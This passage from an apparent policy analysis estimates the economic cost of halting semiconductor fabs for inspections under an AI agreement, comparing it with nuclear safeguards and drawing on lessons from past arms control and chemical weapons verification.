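If inspectors also delayed every reactor's restart by one day, the loss would rise by 0.0003% to 0.0006% of GWP. One day at the reactors costs as much as ten days at the fuel plants, because reactors sell ten times as much. Even with both losses at their upper ends, the total is about 0.0012% of GWP, just over half of Baker's figure. If fuel plants later make up most of their lost output (*k* = 0.2), losing two days of it costs the world as little as $14 million.

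### Chip factories at a round 1% of world output

The fabs' sector share is set at 1% here for simplicity. If inspections stop half the industry for 14 effective days and the world loses only the fabs' own sales, the loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 14/365 × 1, or 0.019% of GWP.

| Effective days lost | A tenth of output | Half of output | All output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0014% | 0.0027% |
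| 14 | 0.0038% | 0.019% | 0.038% |
| 30 | 0.0082% | 0.041% | 0.082% |
| 90 | 0.025% | 0.12% | 0.25% |

The top row covers the checks that appear in most proposals, such as cameras, interviews and the inventory audits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The second row assumes slightly less lost output than is possible with a planned full stop, since a fab that closes for one day loses an estimated two to eight days of output. Samsung's Austin fab lost 17 to 30 days after the 2021 storm, a loss between those in the third and fourth rows.

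The 90-day row fits a halt, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose for plants where tracking isn't in place. No routine inspection would take that long. Deactivating specific fabs, an option Barnett and colleagues list, could also last 90 days, but it would fall in one of the first two columns if those fabs made half of the world's chips or less.

### Chip factories at current sales

At the 1.4% sector share that follows from the December forecast EconoTimes reported, every loss is about 40% larger than in the round example.

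| Effective days lost | A tenth of output | Half of output | All output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% ($0.5 billion) | 0.0019% ($2.5 billion) | 0.0039% ($4.9 billion) |
| 14 | 0.0054% ($6.9 billion) | 0.027% ($35 billion) | 0.054% ($69 billion) |
| 30 | 0.012% ($15 billion) | 0.058% ($74 billion) | 0.12% ($148 billion) |
| 90 | 0.035% ($44 billion) | 0.17% ($222 billion) | 0.35% ($445 billion) |

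Forecasts for the same year have changed a lot. In April Gartner (2026), a market research firm, expected chip sales of about $1.32 trillion, or 1.0% of world output. In August WSTS forecast $1.66 trillion, or 1.3%. For 2027, the latest forecast is $2.6 trillion, which is 2.0% of the $131.9 trillion the IMF projects for world output. The round 1% was therefore a fair estimate in spring but could be half the true share next year.

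Coverage is harder to estimate for a rule limited to AI. In August, Gartner (2026) estimated that AI data centres, including their memory and networking chips, account for 36.5% of this year's chip revenue, and expected that share to exceed 53% by 2030. If inspections stopped only that production, *c* would be 0.365 and one effective day would cost $1.8 billion.

Processor sales give an estimate of similar size. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for one quarter, which at that pace is $430 billion a year, or 0.34% of GWP. The estimate of $316 billion a year for all AI chips, which relied on a guess about how many are new, therefore looks low. But NVIDIA's revenue also includes networking equipment and complete systems, and a fab inspection wouldn't stop all of that work.

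### Break-even points

Setting the fab loss equal to one of the 2023 figures and solving for *d* gives the length of fab shutdown that would match that figure. The nuclear figure is 0.4% × 2/365. If all fabs stop and their sector share is 1%, the fab loss is 1% × *d*/365, so the two are equal when *d* is 0.8 days.

The 2023 chip figure equals the cost of idling 2.3% of all AI chips for one day, if AI chips are treated as the whole world economy. By the same method, it equals the cost of stopping all fabs for 2.3 days, if fabs account for 1% of the world economy. Both comparisons assume a *k* of 1.

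| Production that stops | Share of GWP | Days to equal the nuclear figure | Days to equal the chip figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fabs, round share | 1% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| All fabs, current sales | 1.4% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| All memory production | 0.80% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Chips for AI data centres | 0.51% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| All of TSMC | 0.11% | 7 | 20 |

A single planned stop of every fab, at two to eight effective days, would therefore cost $10 billion to $40 billion, or 0.008% to 0.03% of GWP, which is more than the nuclear figure. The same stop at TSMC alone would cost $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion, which exceeds the nuclear figure only near the top of that range.

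Correcting the nuclear figure makes fab inspections look much more expensive by comparison. If only fuel and enrichment plants stop, for ten days a year each, the loss equals that from stopping all the world's fabs for two to four hours. If those plants stop for two days, the equivalent fab shutdown is 22 to 45 minutes. An inspection that halts every fab is bound to cost more than that, so only inspections that leave nearly all production running could cost as little as the best estimate for nuclear safeguards.

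Baker counted the cost of stopping fabs as roughly similar to the nuclear cost if it was no more than ten times as high. Under his own figure for the nuclear cost, all fabs could lose 5.7 days a year before exceeding that limit. Under the corrected figure, which is based on ten days at fuel-cycle plants, they could lose only 0.8 to 1.6 days, less than the most optimistic estimate for a planned full stop.

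### Long stops with other knock-on factors

All these fab figures use a *k* of 1, which is reasonable for a day or two but less reasonable for a month. The next table compares three assumptions for a shutdown of every fab. In the first, customers have enough chips in stock to keep working, and the fabs later make up half of the lost output. In the second, the world loses exactly the fabs' own sales. In the third, customers have five days of stock and then lose $3.30 of their own output for every dollar of missing chips.

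| Effective days lost | Half made up later (*k* = 0.5) | Fabs' own sales only (*k* = 1) | Five days of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.027% ($35 billion) | 0.054% ($69 billion) | 0.13% ($171 billion), *k* = 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.058% ($74 billion) | 0.12% ($148 billion) | 0.34% ($432 billion), *k* = 2.9 |
| 90 | 0.17% ($222 billion) | 0.35% ($445 billion) | 1.1% ($1.4 trillion), *k* = 3.2 |

The first column becomes implausible as the stop gets longer. Fabs that normally run at 90% of capacity would need more than a year at full speed to make up 45 days of lost production, and few customers hold enough chips to last that long.

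The third column uses a factor of 3.3, which matches this year's chip sales. Elliott and Jackson's factor of 10 applies to the $500 billion chip market in their example. Applying it to this year's sales would imply that $18 trillion of output, a seventh of the world economy, stops when chips run out.

### Why long and wide stops reinforce each other

The simple formula multiplies coverage by length, so it gives the same cost for stopping a tenth of the industry for 30 days as for stopping all of it for three. In practice the partial shutdown is likely to be much cheaper, because the other nine-tenths of the industry can make up some of the lost output.

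Suppose all fabs normally run at a fraction *u* of capacity, and any fab can make any chip. If a fraction *c* of them stops, the rest can produce at most (1 − *c*)/*u* of the industry's normal output. Output need not fall as long as *c* is no more than 1 − *u*. At 90% utilisation, the industry can stop a tenth of its fabs and still deliver every order. If half stop, the rest can make only 56% of normal output, a loss of 44% each day.

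Customers then use up their stocks, which last longer when fewer chips are missing. Stocks that would last five days if every fab stopped last about 11 days if half of them stop. Once the stocks run out, each dollar of missing chips costs the world economy $3.30.

| Length and coverage | Simple formula | With spare capacity and stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, a tenth of fabs | 0.0012% | About 0 |
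| 3 days, half | 0.006% | 0.005% |
| 3 days, all | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| 30 days, a tenth of fabs | 0.012% | About 0 |
| 30 days, half | 0.058% | 0.13% |
| 30 days, all | 0.12% | 0.34% |

Lengthening the shutdown from three days to 30 multiplies the loss by ten in the simple estimate. When the estimate includes stocks and spare capacity, the loss grows by a factor of 24 if half of the fabs stop and 29 if all of them do. Coverage also matters more in a longer shutdown. Stopping all of the fabs instead of half multiplies the loss by 2.3 in a three-day shutdown and by 2.7 in a 30-day one.

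The difference between narrow and wide stops is smaller in practice than in this example, because fabs can't all make each other's chips. If TSMC's most advanced lines stopped, a memory fab with spare capacity couldn't replace their output, so the model applies only within a group of plants that make the same kind of chip. For the latest AI processors, that group might contain two or three plants. Stopping one would remove a third to a half of the supply, far more than the others could make up with their spare capacity.

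### Which assumption matters most

Changing one input at a time shows which inputs most need better evidence. The starting point is a yearly planned inspection that stops production of chips for AI data centres, with two effective days lost. With *s* at 1.4%, *c* at 0.365 and *k* at 1, the loss is 0.0028% of GWP, or $3.6 billion.

| Input | Low value | High value | Resulting loss | High result divided by low |
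|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective days lost | 0.2 | 8 | 0.0003% to 0.011% | 40 |
| Coverage | 0.08 (TSMC) | 1 (all fabs) | 0.0006% to 0.0077% | 12.5 |
| Knock-on factor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0006% to 0.0028% | 5 |
| Sector share | 0.67% (2025) | 2.0% (2027 forecast) | 0.0013% to 0.0039% | 3 |

The number of days affects the estimate most, and the table understates its effect, since the loss falls to zero if inspectors never stop a machine. The low value is for a partial stop of a tenth of a fab, and the high value is for a full stop with a slow restart. Coverage has the second-largest effect and depends mainly on how the negotiators write the rule. The sector share has the smallest effect, although it is the only one of the four inputs that anyone measures regularly.

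The estimated loss ranges from about $7.5 million with all four inputs at their low values to $55 billion, over 7,000 times as much, with all four at their high values. Neither extreme is likely, because all four inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The order changes for a halt of indefinite length. If *d* can range from 14 to 365 days, it alone changes the loss by a factor of 26, and *k* rises with *d*.

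The estimated loss for nuclear plants depends most on whose sales are counted. Counting the output of fuel-cycle plants instead of the electricity that reactors sell cuts the estimated loss to a tenth, while correcting the electricity price cuts it to between a half and a quarter. Raising the days lost at fuel-cycle plants from two to ten multiplies the estimated loss by five.

### Errors that distort the result

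If planned outages were counted, they would make up most of the nuclear estimate. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026), reactors produced 83.7% of their full-power output in 2025. The missing 16.3%, equal to 60 days a year at full power, was mostly due to refuelling, maintenance and repairs. Inspectors often visit during those outages, but attributing all the missing output to safeguards would give a loss of 0.02% to 0.04% of GWP, ten to twenty times Baker's figure. It would be the same mistake to count a fab machine's downtime as a cost of inspection if the machine was already down for maintenance when inspectors examined it.

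Prices from an unusual year can distort both estimates. Energy prices in 2022 may have doubled the nuclear share, and memory prices are now inflating the chip share in a similar way. In April Gartner forecast that in 2026 the price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, would rise 125% and the price of NAND flash storage would rise 234%. It expected memory revenue to triple, mostly because of higher prices. If memory sales had stayed at last year's $230 billion, this year's chip sales would be about $1.01 trillion, or 0.79% of GWP. Stopping all fabs for one day would then cost 0.0022% of GWP instead of 0.0039%. Gartner didn't expect prices to ease meaningfully until late 2027, so current prices are the right ones to use for an inspection next month. For an agreement meant to last decades, an average over several years would be better.

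Mixing sales with value added is harder to spot, because each number may be correct on its own. The knock-on factors above are losses per dollar of chip sales. If a fab's value added were 60% of its sales (an invented figure), using value added for *s* without changing *k* would make the result 40% too low. Adding TSMC's $144 billion a year to NVIDIA's $430 billion counts much of the same production twice and overstates the loss by up to a third.

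## Whether a share of world output shows what states and firms will accept

Baker calculated the two percentages to support a larger argument, that the cost of inspections needn't prevent an agreement on AI. For lost production, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. States accepted nuclear safeguards, which cost about 0.002% of GWP.
2. Inspections of AI chips would cost a similar share.
3. Governments and firms judge such costs in proportion to the economy rather than in dollars.
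4. Lost production therefore shouldn't stop states from accepting chip inspections.

The first premise is weaker evidence than it looks. Baker notes that all but ten states have promised in treaties not to acquire nuclear weapons. But according to DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary from a US Defense Department programme, the IAEA routinely applied safeguards at facilities in only 71 countries. Most of the states that accepted the rules apparently had no plant to stop. The plants that did stop probably lost less than a third of Baker's figure. Nobody tested whether states and firms would have accepted a larger loss, so their acceptance of this one doesn't show how much more they would have tolerated.

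The percentages are enough to show that short yearly inspections of AI chips wouldn't ruin the world economy. The estimated loss is 0.006% of yearly output, which the world produces in about 32 minutes. With real growth of 2.6% a year, it makes up that amount in less than a day. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the loss would be about five hours of output. This conclusion doesn't apply to an open-ended halt to chip production.

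But a loss that is trivial for the world can still be large for the people who bear it, and some of them could block an agreement.

### Who loses the money

Baker may be right that people judge costs relative to some larger amount. But a firm will compare a loss with its own sales, and a government will compare it with its own country's economy, rather than with gross world product.

Baker's figure of 0.006% of world output, or $7.7 billion a year, is the cost of idle chips in data centres. Stopping the fabs could cost as much, and fewer owners would bear the loss. The table shows what the same loss would mean for different groups. It uses round numbers for the size of the Taiwanese and South Korean economies.

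| Who bears the $7.7 billion | Yearly sales or output | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | $128 trillion | 0.006% |
| South Korea | $2 trillion | 0.4% |
| All chip makers | $1.8 trillion | 0.4% |
| Taiwan | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| TSMC and NVIDIA, half each | $144 billion and $430 billion | 2.7% and 0.9% |
| TSMC alone | $144 billion | 5.3% |

Taiwan would lose nearly three days of national output. Most of TSMC's costs would continue while its fabs were stopped, so nearly all of its loss would come out of profit.

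The loss per site differs just as much. Baker's nuclear figure averages $4 million for each of 700 facilities. A loss of $7.7 billion would average $96 million each across 80 modern fabs, or $2.6 billion each across three plants.

In nuclear negotiations, the main producers of uranium and thorium opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing, according to a history that Baker cites. He concludes that states worry more about checks on the steps of the supply chain in which they lead. If the same pattern holds for chips, Taiwan and South Korea would object to inspections of chip factories much more than countries that only buy chips.

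All states could share the loss by paying into a compensation fund in proportion to their output. Taiwan would then pay about $60 million a year and South Korea about $120 million. TSMC would have much less reason to object, but the world would still lose $7.7 billion, because compensation only redistributes the loss.

Safeguards fees in Britain would move money the other way, from operators to the government. BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020), an assessment by the UK's business and energy ministry, considered charging operators for the national safeguards regulator's work. The ministry expected operators to pay £123 million over ten years, including £59 million for the Sellafield nuclear site and £26 million for the enrichment site at Capenhurst. The state owns Sellafield and some of the other sites, so only £49 million would come from outside government.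 The ministry counted that as a transfer with no net effect on society. A measure based on national output would also miss it, even though firms would have to pay.

But governments have been reluctant to pay much for inspections. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass 1996) found that IAEA safeguards funding had barely changed since 1984, even though the amount of material the agency had to check kept growing. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs 2013) put the possible cost of verifying a ban on new weapons material at over $300 million a year. A fund to replace $7.7 billion of lost output would need about 25 times as much. Existing safeguards rules provide for reimbursing some unusual expenses, but not the cost of routine stoppages.

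### The offer that won over Japan and West Germany

In the 1960s, governments argued less about the size of the burden than about whether their competitors would share it. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, describes how this dispute nearly blocked the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft treaty required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors would interfere with the efficient running of their plants and learn their trade secrets, while American and British competitors would face neither problem.

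On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan both said publicly that the offers mattered, and the State Department calls them instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries.

The offers made inspections more expensive in total. The United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the states without nuclear weapons combined, so inspecting them all would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards work. Governments still wanted the offers because they made the burden more equal, so the cost to the world was not their only concern.

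Australia proposed getting most of the benefit more cheaply by having the IAEA carry out full inspections only at American and British plants that had advanced designs or were sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany supported the idea. The US agreement requires the IAEA to use the same procedures as in states without nuclear weapons, and to take account of the US government's duty not to discriminate between similar American firms. From 1981 the IAEA rotated inspections, choosing a different fuel plant and two different reactors about every two years. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American plant that made power-reactor fuel, either for inspections or for reporting alone.

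In practice the burden never became equal. Hibbs describes safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states as extremely limited, mainly because they cost money and usually add little assurance about countries that already have nuclear weapons. According to DTIRP, the IAEA selected no American facilities from 1990 to 1993 because its budget was too tight. When inspections resumed, the United States paid for them. Some governments were still asking for wider coverage in 2013.

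So a largely symbolic offer may be enough to win acceptance, at least if competitors could face the same inspections. The equivalent for chips would be the United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea opening their fabs on the same terms. But TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, so equal rules would still stop more of its production than anyone else's. Baker suggests that countries in an agreement could protect their industries from outsiders with shared export controls and technical cooperation. Those measures wouldn't help TSMC against a competitor inside the agreement whose plants inspectors visit less often.

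Equal rules can also fail if they are enforced unevenly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors choose from the plants that states declare. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says that late or missing declarations put the industries of honest states at a disadvantage, because only their plants are available for inspection. The bureau reported that fewer than 40% of member states had passed all the laws the treaty required.

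### Disruption too small to show up in GWP

Military bases sell nothing, so stopping one for a few days has almost no effect on measured output. But American commanders disliked these stoppages enough that the United States changed how it verified its arms treaties with Russia.

In *The New START Verification Regime*, Gottemoeller (2020) draws on her time as chief US negotiator to describe how inspections disrupted military bases. Under the first START treaty, bases essentially stopped operating while foreign inspectors were on site. Preparing the site, hosting the visit and assessing it afterwards could take days, and a second inspection could follow directly after the first. The submarine force had particular trouble because its boats go to sea on strict schedules.

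START had 12 types of inspection and allowed 28 visits a year. New START followed in 2010. A team of weapons operators and experienced inspectors combined the same tasks into two types of inspection and reduced the limit to 18 visits a year. Each visit could take longer, but inspectors could no longer return to the same base within a year. Gottemoeller wrote in *New START* that fewer disruptions were "highly desired by military commanders".

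The number of sites had fallen faster than the number of visits. The Soviet Union declared 70 facilities when START began, while Russia had 35 under New START. The limits therefore allowed more visits per site, an average of 0.5 a year compared with 0.4 under START, though under New START no base would face several in a row. A yearly total doesn't show when inspections happen, which may matter to operators as much as the total number of days.

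Some critics thought the military got its way too easily. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argues that the United States gave up important checks for minor savings and administrative convenience. He and Gottemoeller agree that operators' convenience influenced the treaty.

The chemical industry's experience is more encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers ordinary commercial plants because many chemicals used in weapons also go into products such as ink and insecticide. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) reported to Congress on the first seven American companies inspected. The companies put their costs at between $6,000 and $107,000 each. Inspections could last up to 96 hours for the riskier of two classes of commercial chemicals and 24 hours for the other.

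By February 2006 the United States had hosted 67 of these inspections. They cost companies an average of about $24,000 each, 55% less than the government had expected in 1999. TSMC takes in that much revenue in about five seconds. Krass found that on-site inspections under earlier treaties also consistently cost less than governments had predicted. Firms' fear of disruption before an agreement may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will feel after a few inspections.

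The cost was low, though, because six of the first seven companies kept operating during the inspection. The other suspended operations for safety reasons and counted the lost business in its costs. The chemical industry therefore shows that firms will tolerate inspections that leave production running, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept regular shutdowns.

The range in costs also shows why compensation could be hard to administer. One company counted a briefing for its executives, another counted a practice inspection, and others counted only the costs from the official notice until the inspectors left. A later US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Report of inspection-related costs* (2010), invites plants to list the cost of shutting down production separately but doesn't require it. Because $400 million is at stake for each day TSMC stops, a compensation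 fund would need much stricter accounts.

Limiting the number of visits can also help make inspections acceptable. US rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) cap inspections of the two lowest-risk classes of chemical plant at 20 a year nationwide. A plant that makes organic chemicals outside the treaty's lists can receive at most two a year. A fab owner might accept a fixed limit on stopped days more readily than a lower average with no limit, because the company could plan for the maximum.

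### What states expect to get for the cost

People also weigh the cost of an inspection against the danger it reduces. Suppose inspections cost $7.7 billion a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, about as much as Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a war over Taiwan. The inspections pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of the disaster by about 0.08 percentage points. If the disaster would cost only $100 billion, they have to lower that chance by 7.7 points. Two governments that disagree about the danger could therefore look at the same share of GWP and reach opposite conclusions.

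Krass wrote that people had become more aware of the cost of arms inspections as the sense of threat fell after the Cold War. In the 1990s, US auditors criticised the Pentagon for spending about $3 million extra to fly inspectors on military aircraft. Krass thought that nobody would have quibbled over that amount in 1988, when Europe was full of weapons.

The United States also gave up permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, a Russian missile factory. By 2009, American teams had spent almost 20 years living near the plant and checking the missiles that left it. Gottemoeller explains that the monitoring was expensive and that inspectors weren't finding any banned missiles. States could drop a similar arrangement at fabs after some years without violations, even if its cost never rises. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) also argued that START's elaborate checks belonged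 to a more dangerous period.

Baker acknowledges this problem with his comparison. He expects states to accept lower verification costs for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority when he wrote. States' acceptance of nuclear safeguards therefore doesn't prove that they would accept the same cost for AI.

But states' priorities can also shift toward more inspection. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. Governments then gave the IAEA more access, including at undeclared sites. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, states would once have considered short-notice inspections an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that states can expand quickly if they become more worried.

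States can also stop accepting inspections. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that by April 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons had expired with nothing to replace it.

### What inspectors might see

Some firms and governments worry more about what an inspector might learn than about lost time. The Soviet Union rejected inspections for the arms agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, according to Baker. A decade earlier, the United States and the Soviet Union had discussed banning all nuclear tests. Visiting a few test sites would have cost the world economy practically nothing, but the two countries couldn't agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal, Mayhew and colleagues write.

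Drug makers raised concerns about commercial secrecy in 2000, while governments were negotiating a verification protocol for the treaty that bans biological weapons. Brock reported that they worried about their trade secrets, the cost of inspections and the reputation of any company that the public linked to biological weapons. A product sample might be enough to give a competitor an advantage. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing among other things that it would put confidential business information at risk.

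GWP is a particularly bad measure of this risk. If a competitor learns how TSMC makes its best chips, some of TSMC's sales may simply move to the competitor. World output may not fall, and it could rise if more companies can make advanced chips. TSMC would still fight the inspection. If it valued its manufacturing secrets at $40 billion, a figure chosen for illustration, a 1% chance of losing them would be an expected loss as large as a full day's sales.

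Inspectors have a good record of keeping secrets. Baker quotes an IAEA report from 1998 that found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970 and no complaint from any government. The first American chemical companies that inspectors visited also believed they had protected their secrets. One moved unrelated barrels to a storeroom, another covered pipe labels, and a third kept sensitive information off the control-room screens. Some prepared summaries so that inspectors didn't have to see raw production data. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave the job.

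Arms inspectors have managed with even less information. Under New START, they counted the objects on top of a missile through a soft cover that hid the design. Inspectors who monitored the gates of a missile plant weren't allowed inside.

Similar methods could work at a fab, since most of the proposed checks don't require inspectors to watch the machines. Finished chips are also less sensitive than drug samples in one respect, because a competitor can usually buy them and take them apart, but half-finished wafers and machine settings could reveal much more.

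However, protecting secrets can take time away from production. If the lines stand still while staff spend half a day covering equipment before a one-day inspection and half a day uncovering it afterwards, the stop lasts two days.
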